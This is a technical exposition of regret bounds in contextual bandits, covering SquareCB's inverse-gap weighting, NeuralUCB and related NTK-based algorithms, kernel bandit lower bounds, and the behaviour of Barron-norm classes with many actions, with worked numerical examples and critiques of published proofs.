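*Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) introduced SquareCB, an algorithm that combines a regression method with Abe and Long's (1999) rule for choosing actions. Each round has four steps.

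1. The regression method predicts a reward ŷ(a) for every action a. Let b be the action with the highest prediction.
2. Every other action gets probability p(a) = 1/(A + γ(ŷ(b) − ŷ(a))), and b gets the remaining probability.
3. The learner draws its action from these probabilities and observes the reward.
4. The regression method updates on that one observation.

At γ = 0 all actions are equally likely, and a larger γ concentrates the probability on b. Suppose three treatments have predicted cure rates of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2. With γ = 20, the second treatment gets probability 1/(3 + 2) = 0.20, the third gets 1/(3 + 8) ≈ 0.09, and the first gets the remaining 0.71. With γ = 200, the first, second and third treatments get about 0.944, 0.043 and 0.012.

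Suppose the third treatment cures 90% of patients, while the other two predictions are correct. With γ = 20, the doctor tries the third treatment about once in eleven rounds. The expected regret per round is 0.71 × 0.3 + 0.20 × 0.4 ≈ 0.29, and the expected squared prediction error is 0.09 × 0.7² ≈ 0.045. If the regression method's total squared error is at most R, this situation can last for only about 22R rounds.

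### From squared error to regret

The general argument rests on an inequality for a single round. Write f⋆(a) for f⋆(xₜ, a) and a⋆ for the best action. Then for any predictions and any true mean rewards between 0 and 1,

Σₐ p(a)[f⋆(a⋆) − f⋆(a)] ≤ 2A/γ + (γ/4) Σₐ p(a)[ŷ(a) − f⋆(a)]².

The left side is the expected regret of the round, and the last sum is the expected squared prediction error. The regret is a sum of three quantities:

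- **Σₐ p(a)[ŷ(b) − ŷ(a)]**, the cost of exploring if the predictions were exact. Each action other than b contributes its gap divided by A + γ × gap, which is less than 1/γ, so the total is at most (A − 1)/γ.
- **Σₐ p(a)[ŷ(a) − f⋆(a)]**, the average overestimate for the actions taken. Since u ≤ 1/γ + γu²/4 for every number u, this is at most 1/γ plus γ/4 times the expected squared error.
- **f⋆(a⋆) − ŷ(b)**, which equals the underestimate u of the best action's reward, minus the gap of that action. Here u ≤ γp(a⋆)u²/4 + 1/(γp(a⋆)). The probability rule makes 1/p(a⋆) at most A + γ × gap, so the last term is at most A/γ plus the gap, and the gap cancels.

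The constants add up to 2A/γ. This calculation includes the squared error at a⋆ twice, and combining the terms for a⋆ removes the duplicate. The cancellation explains the form of the probabilities. An action with a large predicted gap is the best one only if its prediction is badly wrong, and an error that large adds a lot to the squared loss even if the learner rarely tries the action.

Summing over T rounds bounds the expected regret by 2AT/γ plus γ/4 times the total expected squared error. The reward has mean f⋆(xₜ, aₜ), so its noise averages out of the comparison between ŷ and f⋆, and the total expected squared error is at most R. The choice γ = √(8AT/R) gives

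Regret ≤ √(2ATR).

Foster and Rakhlin also prove a bound of 4√(ATR) + 8√(AT ln(2/δ)) that holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The reduction uses no property of the function class, so all the learning takes place in the regression. The regression inputs are pairs (xₜ, aₜ), and aₜ depends on the learner's earlier observations even if the features are independent. The regression guarantee must therefore hold for adaptively chosen inputs, as the online bounds do. For independent features, an alternative is to refit an ordinary batch regression about log T times, which Simchi-Levi and Xu showed in 2020 achieves optimal regret.

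A simpler way to explore is ε-greedy, which takes a uniformly random action with probability ε and the action with the highest prediction otherwise. In their later lecture notes, Foster and Rakhlin point out that it keeps probability at least ε/A on every action, even clearly inferior ones. The random actions add at most εT to the regret. The regret of the other rounds is of order √(ATR/ε), because the learner may test the relevant predictions only with probability ε/A. The best ε gives total regret of order (AR)^(1/3) T^(2/3). If R is of order √T, this grows as T^(5/6), compared with T^(3/4) for inverse-gap weighting.

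A reduction that works with every regression method cannot avoid the factor √A. With A actions and no features, R can be as small as ln A, while every bandit algorithm has regret of order √(AT) in the worst case.

### The rate for a Barron ball

On rewards between 0 and 1 the squared loss has slope at most 2, so R is of order B√(T log d) for a Barron ball of radius B, up to powers of log T. Inserting this into the reduction gives regret of order

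√(AB) · T^(3/4) · (log d)^(1/4).

Reaching an average regret of ε then takes about (AB)² log d / ε⁴ rounds. Doubling the norm or the number of actions quadruples this number, and halving ε multiplies it by 16. Raising d from 100 to 10,000 only doubles it.

This calculation treats f⋆ as a single function of the features and a description of the action, so d is the number of coordinates in the two combined. If each action instead has its own reward function of norm B, the learner must run A regressions. If action a is chosen Tₐ times, the total regret of these regressions is of order B Σₐ √(Tₐ log d), which is at most B√(AT log d). The factor √A in the bandit bound then becomes A^(3/4).

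The sharper regression rate for squared loss, C_d · B^(2d/(2d+3)) T^(d/(2d+3)), improves the exponent of T. Multiplying it by AT and taking the square root gives

Regret ≤ C_d · √A · B^(d/(2d+3)) · T^((3d+3)/(4d+6)),

up to logarithms. This exponent combines the reduction with the entropy of the Barron ball. Foster and Rakhlin give the general form T^((1+p)/(2+p)) for a class with entropy exponent p. With adversarial features they obtain it only for p ≤ 2, a condition that the Barron ball meets in every dimension because p = 2d/(d+3).

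The table compares this with the class of all functions with bounded slope, for which the optimal exponent is (d+1)/(d+2). The numbers of rounds omit all constants, including C_d.

| Input dimension d | Exponent, Barron ball | Rounds to average regret 0.1 | Exponent, bounded slope only | Rounds to average regret 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 1,000 | 0.80 | 10⁵ |
| 10 | 0.72 | about 3,500 | 0.92 | 10¹² |
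| 100 | 0.75 | about 8,700 | 0.99 | 10¹⁰² |

It is unclear whether the exponents for the Barron ball are the best possible. Foster and Rakhlin prove that for every p, some class with entropy exponent p forces regret of order T^((1+p)/(2+p)) even with two actions. They construct this class by slightly modifying a given one, so the lower bound may not hold for the Barron ball itself. For a ball in an RKHS, they describe T^(3/4) as optimal if the only assumption is a bounded norm.

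### Why mean-square accuracy is enough

Dimension matters so little here because the learner's predictions need to be accurate only on average over the situations it meets. The one-round inequality weights each prediction error by the probability of the action. Every action keeps a probability of at least 1/(A + γ), so errors on any action eventually appear in the data. If the predictions are poor in a region of feature space that accounts for 1% of the rounds, those rounds add at most 0.01T to the regret. This argument fails with infinitely many actions, because the learner cannot keep a useful probability on each of them and the best action may lie in the poorly predicted region in every round.

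A reward function slightly outside the class is a more serious problem, because it adds regret that grows linearly with T. If the best function in the class is within ε of f⋆ at every input, the additional regret is of order ε√A · T, as both Foster and Rakhlin and *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) find. We can use this to work out how wide a network the learner needs. By Siegel's theorem, networks of m neurons approximate every function in the Barron ball to within C_d · B/√m at every input. The additional regret is then at most of order √A · BT/√m, which stays below the main term √(AB) · T^(3/4) once m reaches about B√T. For B = 1 and a million rounds, that is about a thousand neurons, ignoring the constant.

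SquareCB adds little computation to the regression method, since it needs only A predictions and one update per round. The regression method is interchangeable. *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026) applies SquareCB's scheme to choosing a language model for each query. *Optimal and Efficient Contextual Combinatorial Semi-bandits with General Function Approximation* (2026) extends the scheme to choosing several actions at once, and *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026) extends it to problems with constraints. The Barron ball, though, still lacks an efficient regression method.

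### Logarithmic regret from a wide network?

The obvious practical choice is a neural network trained by online gradient descent. If the network is wide and its weights stay within a fixed distance of their starting values, R is of order √T, so the bandit regret is of order √A · T^(3/4).

*Contextual Bandits with Online Neural Regression* (Deb, Zuo and colleagues, 2023) states a much stronger result, with regression regret of order log T and hence bandit regret of order √(AT), up to logarithms. The bound contains no norm or effective dimension, and it would beat every rate in the table. The paper also argues that earlier NTK-based bounds can be linear in T in the worst case.

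Their analysis starts from three conditions on the loss in each round, as a function of the network's weights θ. The loss must be convex up to a small error ε. It must satisfy quadratic growth, which means that it exceeds its minimum by at least (μ/2) times the squared distance from θ to the nearest minimiser. And the minimiser must be unique. Under these conditions, gradient descent with step size 4/(μt) has regret at most of order

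(λ²/μ) log T + εT + 2L_min,

where λ bounds the slope of the loss and L_min is the smallest total loss of any fixed weights in the allowed ball.

A wide network violates uniqueness because many settings of its weights fit a single observation. Deb and colleagues therefore add a random term to the network's output. To compute this term, they multiply each weight's displacement from its starting value by a random sign, sum the results, and multiply the sum by a constant over m^(1/4). They average the training loss over about log m independent draws of the signs.

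To make L_min small, Deb and colleagues let the weights move a distance of order √T/λ₀, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK matrix on the inputs. If the network's width is of order T⁵/λ₀⁶, some weights within that distance fit all T outcomes exactly, whatever the outcomes are. They conclude that the learner's total squared loss, not only its regret, is of order log T.

This cannot be true in general. If the reward is a fair coin flip, every prediction has an expected squared error of at least 1/4, so the expected total over T rounds is at least T/4. The bandit bound fails even without noise, because the theorem allows any reward function with values between 0 and 1. Suppose an adversary offers two new actions in each round, with all 2T input vectors orthogonal, and has flipped a coin for each pair in advance to decide which action earns 1 and which earns 0. Past rewards give no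 information about the next pair, so every learner has an expected regret of T/2. For a typical nonlinear activation, λ₀ stays above a positive constant on such inputs, so the theorem's conditions hold.

A norm bound rules out this example, because a function that takes arbitrary values at T orthogonal inputs generally has an RKHS norm of order √T. With B = √T, the kernel regression bound B√T is of order T and therefore vacuous.

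The proof has an error in its treatment of the perturbation. Deb and colleagues show that the perturbation gives the loss upward curvature in any one given direction with high probability, but a unique minimiser requires this in all directions at once. The network has far more than log m weights, so many directions are orthogonal to every drawn vector of signs, and the perturbation adds no curvature in these directions. Averaging over all possible signs would make the minimiser unique, because the perturbation would then be a penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖²/√m, where θ₀ are the starting weights. But the growth constant μ would fall to order 1/√m, so the term (λ²/μ) log T would be of order √m log T, which exceeds T at the required width.

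The experiments support inverse-gap weighting more than they support the theorem. Deb and colleagues turned six classification datasets into bandit problems in which each class is an action and only the correct one earns a reward of 1. They started with equally likely classes and, after every 500 rounds, made the class with the lowest accuracy more frequent. They compared two versions of their method with four other neural bandit algorithms, including ε-greedy, and averaged the results over 20 runs. The version trained with logarithmic loss had the lowest cumulative regret on all six datasets. The squared-loss version also performed consistently, while the other algorithms' results varied widely.

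These networks had 100 hidden neurons and no output perturbation. The theorem's width condition would require about 3 × 10¹³ neurons, multiplied by 1/λ₀⁶, for the first 500 rounds alone. Class labels also follow regular patterns in the features, unlike the coin flips in the counterexample, so a network can learn to predict them on new inputs.

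## How do bandit algorithms built on the neural tangent kernel work, and is their regret sublinear?

SquareCB explores by giving every action some probability, so its regret bound grows with √A and is of little use when the learner chooses among thousands of actions. Algorithms built on the neural tangent kernel (NTK) instead estimate how uncertain the network's reward prediction is for each action, and take the action whose reward could plausibly be highest. The best-known of them, NeuralUCB, has a regret bound that papers often quote as √T. For ReLU networks this omits a factor that also grows with T, and with unfavourable inputs the full bound grows at least linearly in T in any dimension d ≥ 2. Later algorithms have sublinear regret, but the exponent of T is close to 1 in high dimension. A theorem from October 2026 implies that no algorithm can improve that exponent if the learner may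 choose any point on the sphere as its action.

### One round of NeuralUCB

*Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2020) studies a learner that sees one feature vector x for each of A actions in every round. The expected reward of an action is h(x), where h is a fixed unknown function with values between 0 and 1. Each round has four steps.

1. Starting from the random initial weights θ₀, gradient descent fits the network to all past rewards. It minimises half the total squared error plus (mλ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², a penalty that keeps the weights near their starting values.
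2. For each action, the learner computes the gradient of the network's output with respect to all the weights and divides it by √m. The result is a long feature vector φ(x).
3. The learner computes the uncertainty q(x) = √(φ(x)ᵀ Z⁻¹ φ(x)), where Z is λ times the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the actions taken so far.
4. It takes the action with the largest value of f(x) + β·q(x), where f(x) is the network's prediction and β sets the width of the confidence interval.

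The uncertainty q(x) is small if past actions had gradients similar to φ(x). Suppose two actions have orthogonal gradients of length 1, and λ = 1. The learner has taken the first action 99 times and the second never, so the actions' uncertainties are 1/√100 = 0.1 and 1. With predictions of 0.6 and 0.2 and β = 0.5, the optimistic values are 0.65 and 0.70, so the learner tries the second action. Its uncertainty then falls to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71. If its prediction stays at 0.2, its optimistic value is now 0.55, so the learner returns to the first action.

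*Neural Thompson Sampling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) replaces the last step with a random draw. For each action, the learner samples a reward from a normal distribution with mean f(x) and standard deviation proportional to q(x), then takes the action with the highest sample. The regret bound has the same order as NeuralUCB's.

### Where the norm of the reward enters

Training a very wide network is close to kernel ridge regression with the NTK, so the prediction can be wrong for two reasons. Noise in the past rewards shifts it, and the penalty pulls it towards zero. The pull matters more if the true reward function has a large norm. Up to terms that vanish as the network widens, Zhou and colleagues set

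β = τ √(log det(I + G/λ) + 2 log(1/δ)) + √λ · S.

Here τ is the noise level, G is the NTK matrix of the inputs chosen so far, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The learner has to supply S in advance, and S must be at least √(2hᵀG_all⁻¹h), where the vector h lists the expected rewards of all TA feature vectors that appear during the run and G_all is their NTK matrix. hᵀG_all⁻¹h is the squared RKHS norm of the minimum-norm function that matches the expected rewards at these inputs. If the reward function has RKHS norm at most B, then S = √2·B is large enough.

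With probability 1 − δ, the prediction for every action x is within β·q(x) of its true reward. The best action's true reward is then at most its optimistic value, which is at most the optimistic value of the chosen action xₜ. This value exceeds the true reward of xₜ by at most 2β·q(xₜ), so the regret in round t is at most 2β·q(xₜ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the total regret over T rounds is at most 2β√(T Σₜ q(xₜ)²).

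The uncertainties cannot stay large for long. Adding φφᵀ to Z multiplies its determinant by 1 + q², so the sum of log(1 + q(xₜ)²) over all rounds is exactly log det(I + G/λ). If q ≤ 1, which holds for λ ≥ 1 and features of length at most 1, then q² is at most 2 log(1 + q²). Therefore

Regret ≤ 2β √(2T log det(I + G/λ)).

The information gain γ_T is half the largest value that this log-determinant can take over any T inputs. If h were a random draw from a Gaussian process whose covariance is the kernel, and λ the noise variance, half the log-determinant would be the mutual information between h and the T noisy observations. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, introduced regret bounds of this kind for GP-UCB, which follows the same steps with a fixed kernel in place of a network. Inserting γ_T, with λ constant, gives a bound of order

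τ γ_T √T + B √(γ_T T),

up to logarithms. The norm multiplies only the second term, and does so linearly. Zhou and colleagues also restate their theorem for a reward of RKHS norm ‖h‖, as √(d̃T) · √max(d̃, ‖h‖), but the theorem itself gives ‖h‖² under the root.

In that formula, d̃ is their effective dimension, log det(I + G_all/λ) divided by log(1 + TA/λ). It is computed from the inputs that actually appear, whereas γ_T is computed from the worst possible inputs. Other papers define the effective dimension as the sum of μ/(μ + λ) over the eigenvalues μ of the kernel matrix, which counts the directions with eigenvalues well above λ. Salgia, Vakili and Zhao (2022) note in *Provably and Practically Efficient Neural Contextual Bandits* that this count and the information gain agree up to logarithmic factors.

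The bound is of order √T only if γ_T hardly grows with T. If the unit-length features span N dimensions, γ_T is at most (N/2) log(1 + T/(Nλ)), so the bound is about N√T. If all T inputs have orthogonal features, γ_T is (T/2) log(1 + 1/λ) and the bound is of order T^(3/2). Both cases are possible because a wide network has far more than T weights.

### How fast information gain grows for a neural network

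*Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) bounds γ_T for inputs on the unit sphere in d dimensions and activations of the form max(0, z)^s. ReLU is the case s = 1, and larger s means a smoother activation. The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics. These are the analogue of sines and cosines on a sphere, and their degree corresponds to frequency.

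The eigenvalues fall quickly at high degree if the kernel is smooth where the two inputs coincide. The ReLU kernel is not. It has a sharp peak there and decreases in proportion to the angle. For general s, the eigenvalue at degree i is of order i^(−(d+2s−2)). There are about i^(d−1) harmonics up to degree i, so the j-th largest eigenvalue is of order j^(−b), with b = (d+2s−2)/(d−1). With T observations, a direction matters roughly when T times its eigenvalue exceeds λ. About T^(1/b) directions pass this test, which gives

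γ_T of order T^((d−1)/(d+2s−2)),

up to logarithms. For ReLU this is T^((d−1)/d).

A bound of γ_T√T is sublinear only if the exponent of γ_T is below 1/2, which requires s > d/2. An activation would therefore need s = 6 in ten dimensions and s = 51 in a hundred. ReLU fails this condition for every d ≥ 2. On a circle, γ_T is about √T, so the bound grows like T. In ten dimensions the bound grows like T^1.4, although the regret cannot exceed T when rewards lie between 0 and 1. Salgia and colleagues reach the same conclusion about the published bounds for NeuralUCB and Neural Thompson Sampling.

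### Removing a factor of √γ_T

The term B√(γ_T T) is always sublinear for these kernels, but the full bound may not be, because the noise term of β contributes a second factor √γ_T. NeuralUCB needs this factor because its choices depend on past noise. If an action's first rewards are high by luck, the learner takes it more often, so the inputs and the noise are no longer independent. The confidence interval must then hold in every relevant direction simultaneously. For inputs chosen without looking at the rewards, the noise in the prediction at a fixed x has standard deviation at most τ·q(x), and β can be as small as τ√(2 log(1/δ)) + √λ·B.

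*Neural Contextual Bandits without Regret* (Kassraie and Krause, 2021) uses this idea in SupNeuralUCB, which adapts an older method for linear bandits. The algorithm keeps about log T separate groups of past rounds and fits a network to each. In a new round it starts with all A actions and the first group. If the interval for some action is wider than the group's threshold, it takes that action and adds the round to the group. If all intervals are narrow enough, it discards every action whose upper limit is below another action's lower limit, then moves to the next group, where the threshold is half as large. Whether a round joins a group depends on the widths within that group and on rewards in other groups, but not on the group's own rewards, so the shorter intervals are valid. A union bound over the A actions adds only a factor logarithmic in A.

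The resulting regret is of order √(γ_T T), or T^((2d−1)/(2d)) for ReLU. This was the first sublinear bound for neural bandits with arbitrary sequences of inputs, and Kassraie and Krause prove it for both fully connected and convolutional networks. Salgia and colleagues extend the result to smoother activations, with regret of order T^((2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4)).

GP-UCB can also achieve sublinear regret without any grouping if λ grows with T. Whitehouse, Wu and Ramdas (2023), in *On the Sublinear Regret of GP-UCB*, point out that most analyses treat λ as a small constant. With a general λ, the regret bound is τγ_T√T + B√(λγ_T T), where γ_T is about (T/λ)^(1/b). Raising λ lowers the first term and raises the second. For fixed B and τ, the two terms balance at λ = T^(1/(1+b)), which gives regret of order T^((3+b)/(2+2b)). For the ReLU NTK, b = d/(d−1), so the regret is of order T^((4d−3)/(4d−2)).

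This last exponent comes from combining their theorem with the eigenvalue decay that Vakili and colleagues derive. Whitehouse and colleagues assume that the eigenfunctions are uniformly bounded, which spherical harmonics are not. They use this assumption to bound γ_T, but on the sphere the weaker property that the squares of all harmonics of a given degree sum to a constant is enough.

The table gives the exponent of T in each bound. A value of 1 or more carries no information.

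| Input dimension d | NeuralUCB, ReLU | GP-UCB with tuned λ, ReLU | SupNeuralUCB, ReLU | Grouped algorithm, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.17 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 1.49 | 0.997 | 0.995 | 0.985 |

For ReLU, even the best of these bounds guarantees an average regret of 0.1 only after about 10^(2d) rounds, ignoring constants. That is a million rounds in three dimensions and 10²⁰ in ten. The bound for the smoother activation looks better partly because it relies on a stronger assumption about the reward function. As Vakili and colleagues note, the RKHS shrinks as s increases, so a reward function with a kink may have a finite norm for s = 1 and an infinite one for s = 2. For s > 1, the constants in the eigenvalue bounds also grow exponentially with the network's depth.

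Tuning λ may not be enough to make GP-UCB optimal. *On the Suboptimality of GP-UCB under Polynomial Effective Optimism* (2023) proves that, for the widely used Matérn kernels, GP-UCB's regret exceeds the optimal rate if its parameters grow as powers of T, as the usual analyses prescribe. In the hard example, the reward has one peak and many other places where a peak could be. GP-UCB must take many poor actions to rule these places out quickly enough.

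The algorithms rank differently in experiments than in the table. Salgia and colleagues report that grouped algorithms such as SupNeuralUCB do badly in practice because they spend too many rounds on inferior actions. Their algorithm, NeuralGCB, keeps the groups but takes the most optimistic action as soon as that action's uncertainty is of order 1/√t. It also matches exploration rounds with rounds in which it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Its regret bound has the same order as SupNeuralUCB's.

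In experiments, NeuralGCB had lower regret than NeuralUCB, Neural Thompson Sampling, SupNeuralUCB and a linear method on three synthetic reward functions and two classification datasets, over 2,000 rounds and ten runs each. The synthetic problems had four actions and ten-dimensional inputs. The algorithms generally did better with the s = 2 activation than with ReLU. The networks had between 20 and 80 hidden neurons, so these results are little evidence about the very wide networks in the theorems. The gap between the width in theory and in practice is just as large for Neural Thompson Sampling. Its theorem requires a width of order T¹³, up to logarithms, but Zhang and colleagues found 100 neurons sufficient in experiments.

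### Can favourable inputs rescue the NeuralUCB bound?

The exponents above assume worst-case inputs on the sphere. Zhou and colleagues state their bound in terms of the effective dimension of the inputs that appear, which may be much smaller than in the worst case. They also say their analysis assumes only that the reward function is bounded.

Deb and colleagues object that this generality does not ensure a sublinear bound, because S can grow with T. They present a proof that for some rewards the NeuralUCB bound is at least √A · T/√2. The proof uses a reward vector h at 45 degrees to every eigenvector of G_all. No such vector exists when there are more than two eigenvectors, because the squared cosines of the angles must sum to 1.

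Choosing h at random repairs the argument, except for the constant. If each expected reward is set to 0 or 1 by a coin flip, the average of hᵀG_all⁻¹h is at least a quarter of the trace of G_all⁻¹. The TA eigenvalues of G_all have a constant average, so that trace is at least of order TA. Some reward vector therefore requires S of order √(TA). The norm term in the regret bound, √λ · S · √(T log det(I + G_all/λ)), is then at least of order T√A for every λ ≥ 1.

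This is not a defect of the bound, because every learner has linear regret on coin-flip rewards like those in the earlier counterexample to Deb and colleagues' own bound. A correct theorem has to allow for this, and NeuralUCB's does so through S. The objection does refute the claim that boundedness is the only assumption, since a guarantee of sublinear regret also needs a norm that stays small as T grows.

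Deb and colleagues' second objection applies to every reward function. The theorems require the smallest eigenvalue λ₀ of G_all to be positive. If λ₀ stays above a constant, each of the TA inputs adds at least a constant to the log-determinant, and the bound for Neural Thompson Sampling is at least of order A·T^(3/2). The bound is therefore useful only if λ₀ shrinks as T grows. But a smaller λ₀ requires a wider network, because the linear approximation used by Zhou and colleagues needs a width of at least order T⁴A⁴/λ₀⁴.

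The usual reply is that real inputs have structure. Zhang and colleagues show that the effective dimension is small if all inputs lie near a low-dimensional subspace of the kernel's feature space. An example is a recommender system whose inputs are small variations on a few hundred types of user. No two inputs can be identical, because that would make λ₀ zero.

With ReLU, however, γ_T can grow like √T even when the inputs lie in a low-dimensional subspace, for example on a circle in a plane, and γ_T√T can then grow like T. By the count above, polynomial decay of the kernel's eigenvalues makes the effective dimension grow as a power of T, not logarithmically as Deb and colleagues write. Logarithmic growth requires a bounded number of important directions, and polylogarithmic growth requires the eigenvalues to decay exponentially fast.

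### A lower bound for every kernel

The slow rates might still reflect weak algorithms. Ma and Scarlett (2026), in *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits*, rule this out up to logarithmic factors. Their learner may choose any point of a fixed compact set in every round, and sees the value of an unknown function there with normal noise of standard deviation τ. The function has RKHS norm at most B. For every continuous kernel that is not constant, the worst-case expected regret of every algorithm is at least

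c τ √( T γ_T / (1 + log(1 + B²T/τ²)) ),

where γ_T uses λ = τ²/B², and c depends only on the largest distance between the features of two points. Earlier lower bounds covered particular kernels, such as the Matérn family.

The proof builds a collection of functions with narrow peaks, each in a different place. Let ρ = τ²/(B²T), and choose the probability distribution p over inputs that maximises log det(M + ρI), where M is the average of φφᵀ under p. Statisticians call this a regularised D-optimal design, and it describes the most informative way to spread T observations. Its effective dimension is d_T = trace(M(M + ρI)⁻¹). For each input z to which p gives positive probability, define

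f_z(x) = (B/4) √(ρ/d_T) · φ(z)ᵀ (M + ρI)⁻¹ φ(x).

Since p is optimal, these functions have three useful properties:

- Each f_z has RKHS norm at most B/4.
- It reaches its maximum at z, where its value is (τ/4)√(d_T/T).
- At any fixed input x, the root mean square of f_z(x) over a random z from p is at most τ/(4√T).

A typical value is thus smaller than the peak by a factor of at least √d_T. With τ = 1, a million rounds and d_T = 10,000, the peak is 0.025 and a typical value is 0.00025 or less. A learner that doesn't know z gets almost no signal from any single observation.

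Ma and Scarlett make this precise by comparing two situations. In the first, the reward function is f_z for a random z. In the second, it is zero everywhere, so the learner's actions cannot depend on z. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data in the two situations equals the sum of the expected squared rewards f_z(xₜ)² divided by 2τ², which is at most T · τ²/(16T) / (2τ²) = 1/32. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most 1/8 between the two situations.

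Under f_z, the actions the learner takes in the zero situation earn at most τ/(4√T) per round on average, while the peak is (τ/4)√(d_T/T). If d_T is at least 4, the regret is therefore at least (τ/8)√(T d_T). In the real situation the regret can be lower by at most 1/8 of its largest possible value, (τ/2)√(T d_T), so it is at least (τ/16)√(T d_T). A separate construction with two opposite functions covers d_T < 4.

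The logarithm enters when γ_T replaces d_T. Ma and Scarlett show that the logarithm is sometimes necessary. On a finite set of points, γ_T grows like log T while the optimal regret grows like √T. They can remove the logarithm when γ_T grows as a fixed power of T.

The theorem applies to the NTK because the kernel is continuous and the sphere is compact, although the NTK is not among their examples. The uniform distribution on the sphere already has about T^((d−1)/(d+2s−2)) eigenvalues above ρ, and the optimal design's log-determinant is at least as large as the uniform distribution's. So every algorithm has regret at least of order T^((2d+2s−3)/(2d+4s−4)), up to logarithms, which matches the upper bound of Salgia and colleagues.

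Matérn kernels provide a check on this combination. Vakili and colleagues show that the NTK of a network with more than two layers has the same RKHS on the sphere as a Matérn kernel with smoothness s − 1/2. Ma and Scarlett list the exact information gain of a Matérn kernel with smoothness ν in D dimensions as T^(D/(2ν+D)). The sphere has D = d − 1 dimensions, so setting ν = s − 1/2 again gives the exponent (d−1)/(d+2s−2).

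The lower bound also shows how much the norm matters. With λ = τ²/B², the information gain for ReLU is about (B²T/τ²)^((d−1)/d), so for fixed noise the regret is at least of order

B^((d−1)/d) · T^((2d−1)/(2d)),

up to logarithms. Reaching a given average regret takes a number of rounds proportional to B^(2(d−1)). In ten dimensions, doubling the norm multiplies that number by 2¹⁸, or about 260,000.

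So when the learner can choose any action, no exploration rule can avoid the slow rate over the NTK ball. A similar lower bound holds for a Barron ball, because a lower bound for any random-feature ball inside it also applies to the larger class. Regret bounds for optimistic reinforcement learning with wide-network value functions also depend on γ_T.

### Newer algorithms

Work since 2025 has broadened the setting and reached similar conclusions. *Near-Optimal Regret in Adversarial Kernel Bandits* (Zhang, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026) lets the loss function change arbitrarily from round to round, as long as its RKHS norm is always at most B. The learner uses exponential weights, with a regularised estimate of each loss function and a correction for the resulting bias. Its regret against the best fixed action is of order √(T · d* · log N) for N actions, where d* is an effective dimension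 of the kernel. This matches the rate for a fixed reward function up to logarithmic factors.

Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, analyse a method closer to practice. The learner trains several networks on the same history, with different random noise added to the rewards. In each round it picks one network at random and takes the action this network rates highest. The regret is of order d^(3/2)√T + d⁴ for generalized linear models, which include logistic regression, and of order d̃^(3/2)√T for neural networks. The neural network bound has a higher power of the effective dimension d̃ than NeuralUCB's bound.

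The neural result also assumes that the same finite set of A actions is available in every round. A learner that ignores the features can then achieve regret of order √(AT). The neural bound improves on this only if d̃³ is smaller than A.

### A faster rate with few actions

The lower bound of Ma and Scarlett relies on the learner having to search the whole sphere for a peak. If the environment instead offers only a small number A of actions in each round, kernel regression with inverse-gap weighting has a much better guarantee than SupNeuralUCB in high dimension.

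The kernel version of the Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster has squared-loss regret R of order λB² + γ_T, where γ_T is about (T/λ)^((d−1)/d) for the ReLU NTK. For fixed B, the choice λ = T^((d−1)/(2d−1)) makes both terms of order T^((d−1)/(2d−1)). Inserting this into SquareCB's bound √(ATR) gives

Regret of order √A · T^((3d−2)/(4d−2)),

up to logarithms. This exponent combines the regression bound, the reduction and the eigenvalue decay of the NTK. It is 0.70 for d = 3, 0.74 for d = 10 and 0.75 for d = 100, compared with 0.83, 0.95 and 0.995 for SupNeuralUCB. Mean-square accuracy is enough for inverse-gap weighting, while SupNeuralUCB has to shrink a confidence interval at every action it might take. In ten dimensions and over a million rounds, SquareCB has the smaller bound up to about 360 actions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

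## Is a bounded Barron norm enough when there are infinitely many actions?

Inverse-gap weighting achieves regret of order T^(3/4) or better over a Barron ball when the learner chooses from a few actions in each round. If the learner can instead choose any point on the unit sphere, a bounded Barron norm still allows sublinear regret, but the exponent rises to d/(d+1), which is 0.91 in ten dimensions and 0.99 in a hundred. A bound on slope alone gives the same exponent. The exponent is this large because a function with a small norm can have a high peak in one small region and be zero everywhere else.

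The actions lie on a sphere, so the norms below measure input weights by Euclidean length, and a neuron uσ(w·x + c) has size |u|(‖w‖₂ + |c|).

### A neuron that hides its reward

Take a unit vector v and the reward function

f(x) = max(0, v·x − (1 − ε)).

This reward is a single neuron with path norm 2 − ε. Its highest value is ε, at x = v. It is positive only on the cap where v·x exceeds 1 − ε, and by a standard bound that cap covers at most a fraction exp(−d(1 − ε)²/2) of the sphere.

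With d = 100 and ε = 0.5, the bound is about 4 in a million, and the true fraction is about 1 in 20 million. The fraction is this small even though the cap contains every action within 60 degrees of v, because in a hundred dimensions almost all of the sphere is nearly perpendicular to any given direction.

Suppose the environment draws v at random and the rewards have no noise. The learner sees zero reward until one of its actions lands in the cap. These zeros don't reveal the direction of v, so each action has at most a 4-in-a-million chance of being the first to land in the cap, whatever the learner's strategy. Over 100,000 rounds, the probability of finding the cap is at most 0.37. The expected regret is therefore at least 0.63 × 0.5 × 100,000, or about 31,000 out of a possible 50,000.

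The hard part is finding a first action inside the cap. The reward is linear there, so a hundred linearly independent actions in the cap determine v. If the reward were v·x everywhere, the learner could find v without searching, by playing the hundred coordinate directions.

Predicting zero everywhere has a root-mean-square error below 0.001 for this reward, averaged over the sphere, which is an excellent fit by the usual standards of regression. But the prediction is off by 0.5 at the best action, and regret compares the learner with that action in every round.

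### Mean-square error is cheap and uniform error is not

If an estimate is within δ of the true reward at every action, the action with the highest estimate is at most 2δ worse than the best one. A small average error gives no such guarantee. *An L² Analysis of Reinforcement Learning in High Dimensions* (Long, Han and E, 2021) compares how much data the two kinds of accuracy require.

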